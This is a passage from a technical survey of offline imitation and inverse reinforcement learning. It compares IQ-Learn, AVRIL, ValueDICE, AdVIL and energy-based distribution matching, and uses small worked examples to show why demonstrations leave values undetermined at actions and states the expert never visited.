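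Thinning the trajectories breaks the cancellation further. For their offline experiments, Garg and colleagues kept only every 20th step in two of the control tasks and every fifth in the third, to match earlier studies. The $V(s_{t+1})$ subtracted in one transition then no longer reappears in the next recorded one. If the retained steps are a fair sample, the errors average out over many trajectories. The errors may not average out with a single trajectory, which Garg and colleagues also tested. The offline loss is still a usable training objective in all these cases, but it is no longer equivalent to the max-min objective it was derived from.

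### AVRIL: a distribution over rewards

Many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. The exact Bayesian approach would require solving a reinforcement learning problem for each of thousands of sampled rewards. Their method, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), trains two neural networks together instead. One outputs a normal distribution $q$ for the reward of each pair, and the other outputs an ordinary Q-function (not a soft one) that determines the policy. They maximise

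$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')}\Big[\log\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R(s,a))\big)+\lambda\log q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data, and $\beta$ expresses how reliably the expert picks the best action. The first term is again the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. The second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior. Neither of them connects the reward to the behaviour, as *X-KD* (2026) points out in a later summary of the method. The last term makes the connection, by requiring the reward implied by the Q-function to be likely under $q$. Unlike ValueDICE and IQ-Learn, AVRIL computes this implied reward from the expert's recorded next action $a'$, so its bootstrapping involves no action that is missing from the data.

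If the prior is standard normal and the mean of $q$ equals the implied reward, the second term contains half the square of that reward. AVRIL's objective then has nearly the same terms as IQ-Learn's offline loss. Chan and van der Schaar trace this kind of penalty back to Piot, Geist and Pietquin, who in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* trained a classifier on the expert's actions and pushed its implied rewards towards zero.

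AVRIL adds a measure of uncertainty. On a small grid world, the spread of the inferred rewards was largest where the expert had rarely or never been. It is less clear how far to trust the size of the spread. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that AVRIL's distribution matches the exact posterior poorly even on a simple grid world, and that the spread is extremely sensitive to $\lambda$. Within a narrow range of settings, the distribution can shrink to almost a single point or fall back to the prior. Chan and van der Schaar give no rule for choosing $\lambda$.

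### Where each loss uses the learned function

All these losses evaluate the learned function only at states in the demonstrations, but they differ in which actions they consider at those states. In the table, $(s,a,s')$ is a recorded transition, $a'$ under AVRIL is the recorded next action, and $s_0$ is a recorded initial state.

| Method | Term | At recorded pairs | At actions the expert may not have taken |
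|---|---|---|---|
| Deep successor features | squared Bellman error | $F(s,a)$ | $F(s',\cdot)$, actions from the candidate policy |
| Deep successor features | candidate's feature total | none | $F(s_0,\cdot)$, actions from the candidate policy |
| ValueDICE | log of the average exponential | $U(s,a)$ | $U(s',\cdot)$, actions from the learner's policy |
| ValueDICE | start-state term | none | $U(s_0,\cdot)$, actions from the learner's policy |
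| IQ-Learn, general form | $\phi$ of the implied reward | $Q(s,a)$ | $Q(s',\cdot)$, all actions, through $V_Q(s')$ |
| IQ-Learn, general form | start-state term | none | $Q(s_0,\cdot)$, all actions, through $V_Q(s_0)$ |
| IQ-Learn, offline chi-squared loss | log-likelihood | $Q(s,a)$ | $Q(s,\cdot)$, all actions, through $V_Q(s)$ |
| IQ-Learn, offline chi-squared loss | squared implied reward | $Q(s,a)$ | $Q(s',\cdot)$, all actions, through $V_Q(s')$ |
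| AVRIL | log-likelihood | $Q(s,a)$ | $Q(s,\cdot)$, all actions, through the normalising sum |
| AVRIL | divergence from the prior | reward distribution at $(s,a)$ | none |
| AVRIL | consistency of reward and Q-function | $Q(s,a)$, $Q(s',a')$ and the reward distribution at $(s,a)$ | none |

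## Why do demonstrations leave values undetermined where the expert never went?

The offline IQ-Learn loss evaluates Q at the states in the demonstrations and at every action available there. It determines Q to different degrees for the actions the expert took in those states, the actions the expert passed over, and the actions in states the expert never reached. An environment small enough to write out in full shows the difference.

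The environment has two actions, $a$ and $b$. The expert starts in state $s_0$, takes $a$, arrives in $s_1$ and keeps taking $a$, which leads back to $s_1$ each time. In $s_0$, action $b$ would lead to another state, $u$. The expert never takes it, so $u$ does not occur in the demonstrations. Let the discount factor be 0.9 and the penalty weight $1/(4\alpha)$ be 0.5. The data contain two distinct transitions, $(s_0,a,s_1)$ and $(s_1,a,s_1)$. Counting each once, the loss is

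$$\big[V(s_0)-Q(s_0,a)\big]+\big[V(s_1)-Q(s_1,a)\big]+\tfrac12\big[Q(s_0,a)-0.9\,V(s_1)\big]^2+\tfrac12\big[Q(s_1,a)-0.9\,V(s_1)\big]^2,$$

where $V(s)=\log\big(e^{Q(s,a)}+e^{Q(s,b)}\big)$. A full table of values for this environment has six entries. Four of them appear in the formula, and the two for $u$ do not.

### Which values a training step changes

Suppose that Q is 0 for $a$ and −2 for $b$ in both visited states. Then $V\approx0.127$ in each, which is also the size of each cloning term. Both implied rewards are $-0.9\times0.127\approx-0.114$, so the two penalties add only 0.013, and the loss is about 0.267. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves each entry against the derivative of the loss:

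| Entry | Derivative of the loss | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|
| $Q(s_0,a)$ | −0.233 | rises |
| $Q(s_0,b)$ | +0.119 | falls |
| $Q(s_1,a)$ | −0.052 | rises |
| $Q(s_1,b)$ | +0.144 | falls |
| $Q(u,a)$ and $Q(u,b)$ | 0 | no change |

The signs follow from a general rule. Let $\rho=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ be the implied reward of a recorded transition $(s,a,s')$, and let $\pi$ be the softmax policy. The transition contributes

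$$\frac{\partial}{\partial Q(s,a)}=-\big(1-\pi(a\mid s)\big)+\frac{\rho}{2\alpha},\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial Q(s,b)}=\pi(b\mid s),\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial Q(s',c)}=-\frac{\gamma\rho}{2\alpha}\,\pi(c\mid s'),$$

where $b$ is any other action in $s$ and $c$ is any action in $s'$. If several transitions involve the same entry, their contributions add up.

The cloning term raises the value of the expert's action and lowers the value of every alternative in proportion to that alternative's current probability. The penalty moves the implied reward towards zero, partly by changing the values at the next state. When the implied reward is positive, the penalty raises those values, including the values of actions the expert did not take. Both transitions in the example lead to $s_1$. If their implied rewards add up to more than $2\alpha/\gamma$, or about 1.11, the penalty outweighs the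 cloning term there, and a training step raises the value of $b$. At the starting values above, both implied rewards are negative, so the penalty also lowers the value of $b$.

### Actions the expert took

The recorded choices don't determine the overall level of the values in a state, as the earlier example of adding 10 to both showed. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves this for the form of the objective with a start-state term. By the telescoping identity, adding any function of the state alone, $c(s)$, to all the Q-values raises the expert's average implied reward by $1-\gamma$ times the average of $c$ over the initial states. The start-state term cancels exactly this amount. Only the penalty selects a level, and Kang describes the result as a preference built into the penalty, which does not identify the true reward. Moulin and colleagues also observe that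 IQ-Learn relies heavily on regularising both the policy and Q, because the underlying objective can be highly non-smooth without it.

In the example, suppose the expert earns a reward of 1 at every step. The true return from $s_1$ is then $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. Setting Q to 10 for $a$ and 8 for $b$ in both visited states gives the same policy as 0 and −2, but raises the loss from 0.267 to about 1.04. The penalty is smallest when the values are near zero, regardless of what the expert earned. The loss therefore determines Q for the demonstrated actions, but the result need not be close to the expert's return.

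### Actions the expert passed over

Lowering Q for $b$ from −2 to −5 in both visited states reduces the loss from 0.267 to about 0.013. At −10 the loss is about 0.0001, and it approaches zero as Q for $b$ goes to minus infinity, so no finite value is best. In practice, Q for $b$ stops falling because the designers stop training or because some other penalty, such as one on the size of a network's weights, offsets the gain.

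The demonstrations and the loss would be the same even if $b$ led to a state as good as $s_1$ or better, so the low value of $b$ is not an estimate of what $b$ would lead to. If a clinician always prescribed the same one of two equally good drugs, this method would keep lowering the value it learned for the other drug from the clinician's records.

Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem even though its data include rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) describes the Q-values of actions outside the dataset as "undefined" and proposes a method that never evaluates them. IQ-Learn has to evaluate them because the softmax policy compares each recorded action with every alternative.

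More demonstrations help if the expert's choices are partly random. As Kang points out, an expert who follows a softmax policy with bounded Q-values gives every action a positive probability in every visited state. With enough data, $b$ will eventually appear in $s_0$, and its frequency will show how far its value is below $a$'s. If the expert takes $b$ once in a hundred visits, the soft Q-values differ by $\log 99\approx4.6$. The demonstration in which the expert takes $b$ would also include a visit to $u$.

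The learner can need a lot of data, though. If the true difference is 5, the expert takes $b$ about 0.7% of the time, and there is a 51% chance that it never does so in 100 visits to $s_0$. A deterministic expert never takes $b$, however many demonstrations there are.

### States the expert never reached

If $Q(u,a)=0$ and $Q(u,b)=5$, the softmax policy takes $b$ in $u$ with a probability of 99.3%. If the two values are swapped, it takes $a$ with the same probability. The loss is 0.267 in both cases because neither value appears in it. Two learners could therefore fit the demonstrations equally well but usually choose different actions in $u$.

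It may seem that the value of $u$ should at least affect the decision in $s_0$, because $b$ leads there. If the reward were known, it would: the Bellman equation would set $Q(s_0,b)$ to $r(s_0,b)+0.9\,V(u)$, and a worse $u$ would make $b$ less attractive. In inverse learning the reward is unknown, and the loss imposes no equation on the pair $(s_0,b)$. A change in $V(u)$ alters only the implied reward:

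$$R(s_0,b)=Q(s_0,b)-0.9\,V(u).$$

If both values at $u$ are 0, then $V(u)=\log2\approx0.69$, and the implied reward for $b$ is about −2.6. If both are −100, then $V(u)\approx-99.3$, and the implied reward is about +87.4. In the second case, $b$ earns a large immediate reward but leads to a state with a very low value. In both cases, the policy in $s_0$ chooses $a$ with a probability of 88%.

Restricting the range of values narrows the possibilities but does not determine the values. *LS-IQ*, for instance, clips the values in its training targets to the range that bounded rewards can produce, to stop them from exploding. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that range is −10 to 10. If the values at $u$ stay within this range, the implied reward for $b$ can still be anything from about −11.6 to +6.4, and either action can still be preferred in $u$.

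A learner with only the demonstrations could not compute these implied rewards anyway, because the demonstrations do not show that $b$ leads to $u$. Garg and colleagues note that recovering a reward from their Q-function requires the next state, which must come from the environment or a model of its dynamics.

Other methods for the strict setting have the same gap. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Rethinking ValueDice* that ValueDICE's offline objective gives the policy no guidance at unvisited states, although its derivation begins with matching entire occupancy measures. Behavioural cloning gives no guidance there either. In a table, Li and colleagues write the cloned policy as the expert's observed action frequencies in visited states and, by convention, equal probabilities for all actions elsewhere.

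Adding rewards to the same records would not be enough. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) proves that, in a deterministic environment, a form of Q-learning restricted to recorded actions finds the best policy the dataset can support. The guarantee covers only trajectories that start from a state in the dataset, which excludes states like $u$.

The learner has no record of what happens in $u$ and afterwards. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes an environment in which the expert always takes the same action and lands at random in one of several states. A small set of demonstrations misses some of these states, and a cloning learner has no basis for choosing an action in them. A learner that can run its policy in the environment and tries to match the expert's occupancy measure finds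 that the expert's usual action may lead back to demonstrated states, and takes it.

*LS-IQ* provides a formula for what interaction adds to IQ-Learn itself. In their interactive experiments on continuous control, Garg and colleagues penalised the squared reward on the learner's own state-action pairs as well as on the expert's. With equal weights on the two, *LS-IQ* shows that the best reward is proportional to

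$$\frac{\mu_E(s,a)-\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_E(s,a)+\mu_\pi(s,a)}.$$

At a pair that only the learner visits, this ratio is −1, the lowest possible reward. An interactive learner that reached $u$ would therefore get training targets there from its own transitions, but the strict setting has no transitions from $u$.

### What a neural network puts there

A table has a separate entry for each state-action pair, so training never changes the entries for $u$. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so an update based on $s_0$ and $s_1$ usually changes the values at $u$ too. The network therefore always returns a learned value for $u$, but the demonstrations cannot show whether it is right.

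A miniature model shows where this value comes from. Place the states on a line, with $s_0$ at $x=0$, $s_1$ at $x=1$ and $u$ at $x=-1$. Fix Q at 0 for $a$ everywhere, and for $b$ let

$$Q(x,b)=\theta_0+\theta_1x+\theta_2\,x(x-1).$$

With $\theta_0=-2$ and $\theta_1=0$, the value of $b$ is −2 in both visited states, as before. The last term is zero at $x=0$ and $x=1$, so the loss is 0.267 for any $\theta_2$. But at $u$, the last term equals $2\theta_2$. If $\theta_2=0$, the value of $b$ at $u$ is −2 and the policy takes $a$ there with probability 88%. If $\theta_2=3$, the value is 4 and the probability of $a$ is 1.8%.

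The architecture determines whether $\theta_2$ exists. If it does, gradient descent leaves it at its initial value, because the derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta_2$ is zero. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, instead shrinks it towards zero. None of these influences depends on what happens at $u$.

Training on the demonstrations changes the shared weights $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, and this also changes values at unvisited states. There, the value of an action the expert passed over can rise or fall, depending on where the model's features place the state. From the starting values above, one training step lowers the value of $b$ at $s_0$, $s_1$ and the unvisited state $u$, but raises it at $x=-3$, an unvisited state further out.

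Real networks have far more weights, and few of those weights have a derivative of exactly zero, but many different settings can still fit the recorded states equally well. Experiments suggest that the choice of setting affects performance. Li and colleagues trained on a single expert trajectory in simulated locomotion tasks. ValueDICE performed poorly when they removed its orthogonal regularisation, which discourages overlap between the patterns that different units of a layer respond to. Cloning had deteriorated as training went on, but it nearly matched the expert once they added a small amount of weight decay. Neither penalty uses any information about locomotion. The experiments do not isolate the effect on unvisited states, since regularisation also affects the fit close to the recorded ones.

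A network can still guess well where the expert never went. Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn generalised well when they changed the distribution of initial states or the goals. This is plausible if similar states call for similar actions and the network represents them as similar. Whether both conditions hold depends on the task and the network, and held-back demonstrations can test this only in the region where the expert goes. Theoretical guarantees are limited to the same region. Kang analyses an inverse method that can use neural networks and assumes that the reward of one action in each state is known. Even then, the method recovers Q only where the expert's data reach. The bound on its error weights each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it, so even a large error at $u$ adds nothing to the bound.

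Designers can also set the values outside the data deliberately. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, turn a cloned policy into a reward by inverting the soft policy update. An action's reward is proportional to the log-ratio of its probability under the cloned policy to its probability under a reference policy. If the reference gives two actions equal probability and the cloned policy takes one of them 90% of the time, that action has a log-ratio of $\log1.8\approx0.59$ and the other has a log-ratio of −1.61. If the cloned policy reverts to equal probabilities in unfamiliar states, every action there has a reward of zero. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) uses this reward to improve large pretrained policies, because it encourages an agent to stay near the demonstrations and to return to them after leaving.

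The zero reward in unfamiliar states comes from how the designers built the policy and the reference. It also doesn't indicate which action leads back to familiar states. Watson and colleagues refine the cloned policy with further interaction or additional data. An offline method by Zeng and colleagues, which Kang reviews, instead fits a model of the environment and adds a penalty that discourages high values outside the data. This penalty may well be prudent, but the low values it produces are not evidence that the states are bad.

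### The last state of a recording

The final state of a recorded trajectory is a borderline case. It is the next state of the last transition, so its value is part of a training target. But if the recording stopped there, the data contain no action taken from it.

Suppose a trajectory runs from $s_0$ through $s_1$ to $s_2$ and stops, with no state repeated. The last penalty in the loss includes $V(s_2)$, but no cloning term covers $s_2$. Swapping the values of two actions at $s_2$ leaves $V(s_2)$ unchanged, so the data provide no basis for ranking those actions. Training can still widen a chance difference between their values. When the implied reward of the last transition is positive, the penalty raises each action's value at $s_2$ in proportion to that action's current probability, so the action that already had the highest value gains the most.

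The overall level of the Q-values is also undetermined, and this affects the earlier states. Adding $k$ to all Q-values at $s_2$, $0.9k$ to those at $s_1$ and $0.81k$ to those at $s_0$ leaves the policy unchanged in every state. The implied reward of the last transition changes by $0.9k-0.9k=0$, and that of the first by $0.81k-0.9\times0.9k=0$, so every $k$ gives the same loss. In the first example, the level was determined because $s_1$ led back to itself. A shift there would have had to equal 0.9 times itself, which is only possible if the shift is zero.

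*LS-IQ* identifies the same problem in cyclic tasks such as walking, where researchers often cut the expert's trajectories at a fixed length. Unless a trajectory reaches an absorbing state, bootstrapping does not fix the scale of Q, which makes training more variable. *LS-IQ* removes the ambiguity by assuming that the expert earns the maximum reward forever. It replaces the bootstrapped target on expert transitions with the return of such an expert, the constant $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, every demonstrated pair gets a target of 100. The fixed targets significantly improved performance in interactive experiments, although their justification was only intuitive.

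Garg and colleagues set the value of the last state to zero if the episode really ended there. *LS-IQ* objects that zero is a substantive assumption, and tests it on a task where a point must reach a target without touching a forbidden area. Touching the area ends the episode, and the expert never does so. An interactive IQ-Learn agent that valued the end of an episode at zero did not consistently reach the target. It succeeded when it treated the ending as a state that repeats forever and earns the reward assigned to the learner's own transitions.

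Sometimes the problem's definition determines the value. *DO-IQS* (2025) studies optimal stopping, which means deciding when to end a process and collect a gain. Stopping leads to a state with no further rewards, so that state's value is zero.

Another way to avoid the problem is to require that every recorded next state be either terminal or the start of another recorded transition. The proof in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* assumes such a "coherent" batch. A truncated trajectory breaks this condition once, but a thinned one, such as those in Garg and colleagues' offline experiments, breaks it at almost every step because the dataset usually omits the action taken in the next state.

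If values are stored in a table and no state repeats, the learner can then set $V(s')$ to $Q(s,a)/\gamma$ for each retained transition. This makes every penalty zero without changing the policy at any state that has a recorded action, so only the cloning term remains. In a network, the penalty would still have some effect, because consecutive states are usually similar and shared weights keep their values close.

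## What do these objectives add to behavioural cloning?

On thinned demonstrations, a table of values can make the penalty in IQ-Learn's offline loss zero without changing the policy, so only the cloning term has any effect. Complete demonstrations change this less than one might expect. To see why, split each soft Q-value into two parts:

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The first part is a level shared by all actions in the state, and the second is the policy. In the tabular case, any policy can go with any set of levels, and the cloning loss depends only on the policy. What IQ-Learn adds to cloning therefore depends on how the remaining term in its objective connects the levels to the policy. The same is true of the energy-based method of Jarrett and colleagues.

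### IQ-Learn: cloning with a penalty

Without the reward penalty, the telescoping identity reduces IQ-Learn's offline objective to the average of $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ over the expert's state-action pairs. Since $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ equals $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, maximising this objective over Q-functions is the same as cloning with a softmax policy. Jarrett and colleagues had found the same equivalence a year earlier by starting from cloning, which they showed amounts to inverse reinforcement learning with no constraints on the reward.

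The chi-squared penalty is thus the only thing that IQ-Learn adds offline. (With interaction, Garg and colleagues note, the loss does not simplify in this way.) In terms of levels and policy, the full offline loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\Big[\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

Consider demonstrations that contain one action and one next state for each visited state. A table can then make every square zero by setting

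$$V(s)=-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\gamma V(s').$$

This works for any policy that gives the recorded actions some probability. For each such policy, the lowest loss that any choice of levels can reach is the policy's cloning loss, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. In the two-action environment of the previous section, Q-values of 0 and −2 in both visited states gave a loss of 0.267. Adding 1.14 to all four values leaves the policy unchanged but makes both implied rewards zero, which lowers the loss to 0.254, the cloning loss alone.

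Applying the formula repeatedly along a trajectory shows that $V(s)$ is the discounted sum of the cloning losses from $s$ onwards. It is zero if the learner predicts the expert's later actions perfectly and rises as those predictions get worse, so it has little to do with how well the expert is doing.

The penalty can affect the policy if the expert takes different actions in the same state. Suppose a single state has two actions, both leading back to it, and the expert takes $a$ 90% of the time. The best level makes the average implied reward zero, so the penalty reduces to the variance of $\log\pi$ over the expert's choices, which is smallest when both actions are equally likely. With a penalty weight $1/(4\alpha)$ of 0.5, the loss is lowest when the learner takes $a$ about 78% of the time.

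More demonstrations would not bring the learner closer to 90%. IQ-Learn minimises the distance between the two occupancy measures minus an entropy bonus, and here the minimum is a more random policy that leaves some distance between them. A larger $\alpha$ reduces the effect. Jarrett and colleagues object to penalties on implied rewards for a similar reason, that they bias the policy.

The penalty connects a decision to its consequences when two recorded actions lead to different states. Both implied rewards are zero only if each action's probability is proportional to $e^{\gamma V(s')}$, where $s'$ is the state it leads to. The penalty therefore favours the action that leads to the state with the higher level, $V(s')$. With zero rewards, levels are higher where later choices are more random, so the penalty favours keeping options open. This preference comes from the entropy bonus and the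 assumption of small rewards, not from the expert's behaviour, although that behaviour can override it.

### What the penalty can do in a network

A neural network usually cannot set each level independently, because the same weights produce the levels and the policy. In an extreme case, the network assigns the same level to all visited states. The penalty then reduces to the variance of $\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ over all recorded pairs, which does not depend on the next state even though the penalty's formula includes it. This variance gives extra weight to the decisions that the policy predicts worst. That could help if the learner has underfit these decisions, but it could hurt if the expert is more erratic in those states.

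Most networks fall somewhere between this extreme and a table. Their levels can vary, but similar states tend to get similar levels. The penalty then encourages the level to change from one visited state to the next in line with the probability of the action between them. Adjusting the weights to achieve this also changes the features that the policy uses. For example, two patients with different vital signs may both move to the same stable condition after treatment. Unlike the cloning loss, the penalty links the values of both starting states to the value of that condition, so the network may come to represent the patients as more alike.

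The penalty favours small implied rewards and consistent values. This could improve the policy in unfamiliar states, but it isn't guaranteed to, because its usefulness depends on whether the task has that structure. The penalty also doesn't supply the missing information about actions the expert did not take.

### ValueDICE and the case of zero discount

ValueDICE has no explicit likelihood term, so its relation to cloning is harder to see. Li and colleagues begin with the special case $\gamma=0$ in a table. For one trajectory of $T$ recorded pairs, with every recorded state treated as a possible initial state, the objective becomes

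$$\max_\pi\;\min_U\;\;\log\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e^{U(s_t,a_t)}\Big)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[U(s_t,a)\big].$$

(Li and colleagues write sums instead of averages. With sums, adding a large constant to $U$ would lower the objective without limit.)

If the policy gives some probability to an action $b$ that the expert never took in $s_t$, then $U(s_t,b)$ appears only in the second term. The inner minimisation can raise it without bound, which drives the objective to minus infinity. The best policy therefore uses only recorded actions and, by the Donsker–Varadhan identity, uses them exactly as often as the expert did. In the theorem, this cloned policy is one of the global optima rather than the only one, since the objective places no condition on behaviour in unvisited states.

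Setting the discount to zero removes the next state from the objective, so this theorem does not show what next states might contribute. But Li and colleagues also found that the zero-discount version could outperform plain cloning in offline tests, an advantage that cannot have come from information about next states.

### ValueDICE with a positive discount

Li and colleagues expect the same reduction to hold for $\gamma>0$, because the objective still gives no guidance at unvisited states. They do not prove it and call the proof "technically challenging". The two-action environment shows why the reduction is plausible. With $\gamma=0.9$, the expert's occupancy is 0.1 for action $a$ in $s_0$ and 0.9 for action $a$ in $s_1$. Write $U_0$ and $U_1$ for the values of $a$ in the two states. For a policy that always takes $a$, the objective is

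$$\log\big(0.1\,e^{U_0-0.9U_1}+0.9\,e^{0.1U_1}\big)-0.1\,U_0.$$

Its minimum is 0, at $U_0=U_1$. If the policy takes $b$ in either state with positive probability, the inner minimisation can drive the objective to minus infinity by raising $U$ for $b$. The cloned policy is therefore the only optimum in the visited states.

The same environment also shows one thing that can go wrong. Suppose the recording stops after the first transition, from $s_0$ to $s_1$. For the policy that always takes $a$, the objective is now

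$$U_0-0.9\,U_1-0.1\,U_0=0.9\,(U_0-U_1),$$

which falls without limit as $U_1$ rises. The same happens for every other policy, so the objective no longer ranks them. Regularisation and limited training then help to determine the result, as they do for IQ-Learn.

### A theorem about a related method

Li and colleagues give a more general result for a different way of matching occupancies. This method minimises the sum of absolute differences (the $\ell_1$ distance) between the learner's and the expert's visit probabilities at each step of an episode of fixed length $H$. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance stays finite when one policy visits pairs that the other never does. The theorem assumes a tabular setting, a deterministic expert and a single recorded trajectory. It also requires the policy to give all actions equal probability in any state that the trajectory does not contain at that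 step. Under these conditions, the theorem states that the cloned policy is the unique optimum.

The proof works backwards from the last step. If $s_H$ and $a_H$ are the last recorded state and action, the loss at that step is

$$2\big(1-\Pr{}_\pi[s_H]\;\pi_H(a_H\mid s_H)\big).$$

The loss is lowest if the learner always takes $a_H$ when it gets there. The proof then applies a similar argument to each earlier step. The result is easy to confirm when transitions are deterministic and the episode always begins in the same state, because the cloned policy then retraces the recorded trajectory with zero loss, and any other choice along the way makes the loss positive.

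With random transitions, the theorem fails as stated. The proof compares the recorded action with its alternatives through their effect on one later step, whereas the loss adds up the effects on all later steps. Take an episode of three steps. In the first state, the expert takes $a$ and happens to reach a state $g$, where it stays. But $a$ leads to $g$ only 10% of the time and otherwise to a state from which $g$ is out of reach, whereas $b$ always leads to $g$. The losses are:

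| First action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, as recorded | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| $b$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A policy that matches the recorded occupancy as closely as possible therefore has to take $b$, which the cloned policy never does. The theorem needs an extra condition, such as deterministic transitions.

This example does not help an offline learner, though, because choosing $b$ requires knowing where $b$ leads, and only a learner that can act in the environment could find that out. The case for the offline reduction therefore rests more on this missing information than on the theorem.

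Li and colleagues measured the cloning loss of policies that ValueDICE had trained on a single trajectory, and concluded from it that ValueDICE and behavioural cloning are closely related offline. In the blog version of their study, they conjecture that other adversarial methods reduce to cloning offline.

### Moment matching: the same worst case

Li and colleagues' argument concerns a fixed, finite dataset. A different argument applies even with unlimited demonstrations. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, start from the performance difference lemma, which rewrites the imitation gap. For episodes of $H$ steps without discounting, it states that

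$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(Q_t^\pi(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[Q_t^\pi(s_t,a)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The average on the right is over the expert's states only, so it might seem that demonstrations are enough to compute the gap. But $Q^\pi$ is the learner's own Q-function under the true reward, and the demonstrations do not determine it. Swamy and colleagues therefore replace it with the worst case over a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate functions:

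$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[f(s_t,a)\big]-f(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big].$$

Swamy and colleagues call the average of such a function a moment. A learner that makes the right-hand side small matches the expert's moments for every $f$ in the class. They place both cloning and ValueDICE in this group of methods. If the functions are scaled to lie between −1/2 and 1/2 and the learner's average mismatch per step is at most $\varepsilon$, the imitation gap is at most $2\varepsilon H^2$. One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps and the other from the size of the Q-values, which can reach $H$ when each reward is between −1 and 1.

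Their example of the worst case is a cliff. One wrong action, which the expert never takes, puts the learner in a state it can never leave, where it loses 1 point per step. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the learner has a 10% chance of taking the wrong action in the first state and otherwise behaves perfectly. On the expert's trajectories, the 10% mismatch occurs at one step in 100, so the average mismatch is 0.001. When the learner acts for itself, it has a 10% chance of losing about 100 points, so its expected return is about 10 points below the expert's. The bound allows a gap of up to 20.

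A method that runs the learner's policy and compares rewards step by step would also count the time at the bottom of the cliff, so it would measure a mismatch of about 0.1 for the same policy, a hundred times as much. Swamy and colleagues show that the gap for such methods is at most $2\varepsilon H$. An interactive learner that reduced its mismatch to 0.001 would therefore have a gap of at most 0.2.

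Cloning and ValueDICE share a worst-case bound, but they can still learn different policies, and one could do better than the other on a particular task. Li and colleagues point out that the moment-matching argument applies mainly at the population level (with infinitely many samples), while their own argument concerns which policy is learned from a finite dataset. In both arguments, the problem arises because offline training compares actions only in states the expert visited.

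### What the class of Q-functions can add

Swamy and colleagues also turn the bound into an algorithm, Adversarial Value-moment Imitation Learning (AdVIL). One network searches for the function $f$ with the largest mismatch, and the policy is trained to reduce that mismatch. They show that a telescoping substitution like the one in ValueDICE leads to the same objective. Unlike ValueDICE, AdVIL has no average of an exponential to estimate. Its loss for a recorded pair is simply

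$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[f(s,x)\big]-f(s,a),$$

which does not contain the next state.

If $\mathcal F$ contains every function between −1 and 1, the $f$ that maximises the mismatch equals 1 for actions the learner takes more often than the expert and −1 for actions it takes less often. The mismatch in each state is then $\sum_a|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_E(a\mid s)|$. Minimising this sum is behavioural cloning with a different measure of disagreement in place of the log-likelihood.

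With a smaller class of functions $f$, the objective can penalise some mistakes more than others. If every $f$ in the class gives nearly equal values to braking gently and coasting, a driving policy that confuses the two gets only a small penalty. Swamy and colleagues see this weighting as AdVIL's advantage over cloning, which gives all errors in the choice of action the same weight. But they note that a suitable class can be far more complex than a class of rewards, because it has to capture both the dynamics and the choices of any policy. For actions outside the demonstrations, the designers have to supply the knowledge of where those actions lead.

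### Energy-based distribution matching

Jarrett and colleagues wanted to use a different kind of information: how often the expert visits each state. Their method, energy-based distribution matching (EDM), adds a model of these visits to the cloning loss without adding any parameters. It uses the policy network's logits, the scores that the softmax turns into action probabilities. Write them as $Q(s,a)$, since they play the same role as the soft Q-values above, and let $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ as before. EDM treats the logits as a joint model of states and actions:

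$$p(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{Z},\qquad p(s)=\sum_a p(s,a)=\frac{e^{V(s)}}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 over all states and actions. An energy-based model assigns each state an energy $E(s)$, and states with lower energy are more likely. In EDM, the energy is $E(s)=-V(s)$.

Cloning leaves the level $V(s)$ free, and EDM uses this freedom to represent how often the expert visits the state. Its ideal loss is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's states and actions together:

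$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[\log p(s)\big].$$

The first term is the cloning loss. The second is hard to compute because $Z$ covers every possible state. Jarrett and colleagues avoid computing it by using an occupancy loss with the same gradient,

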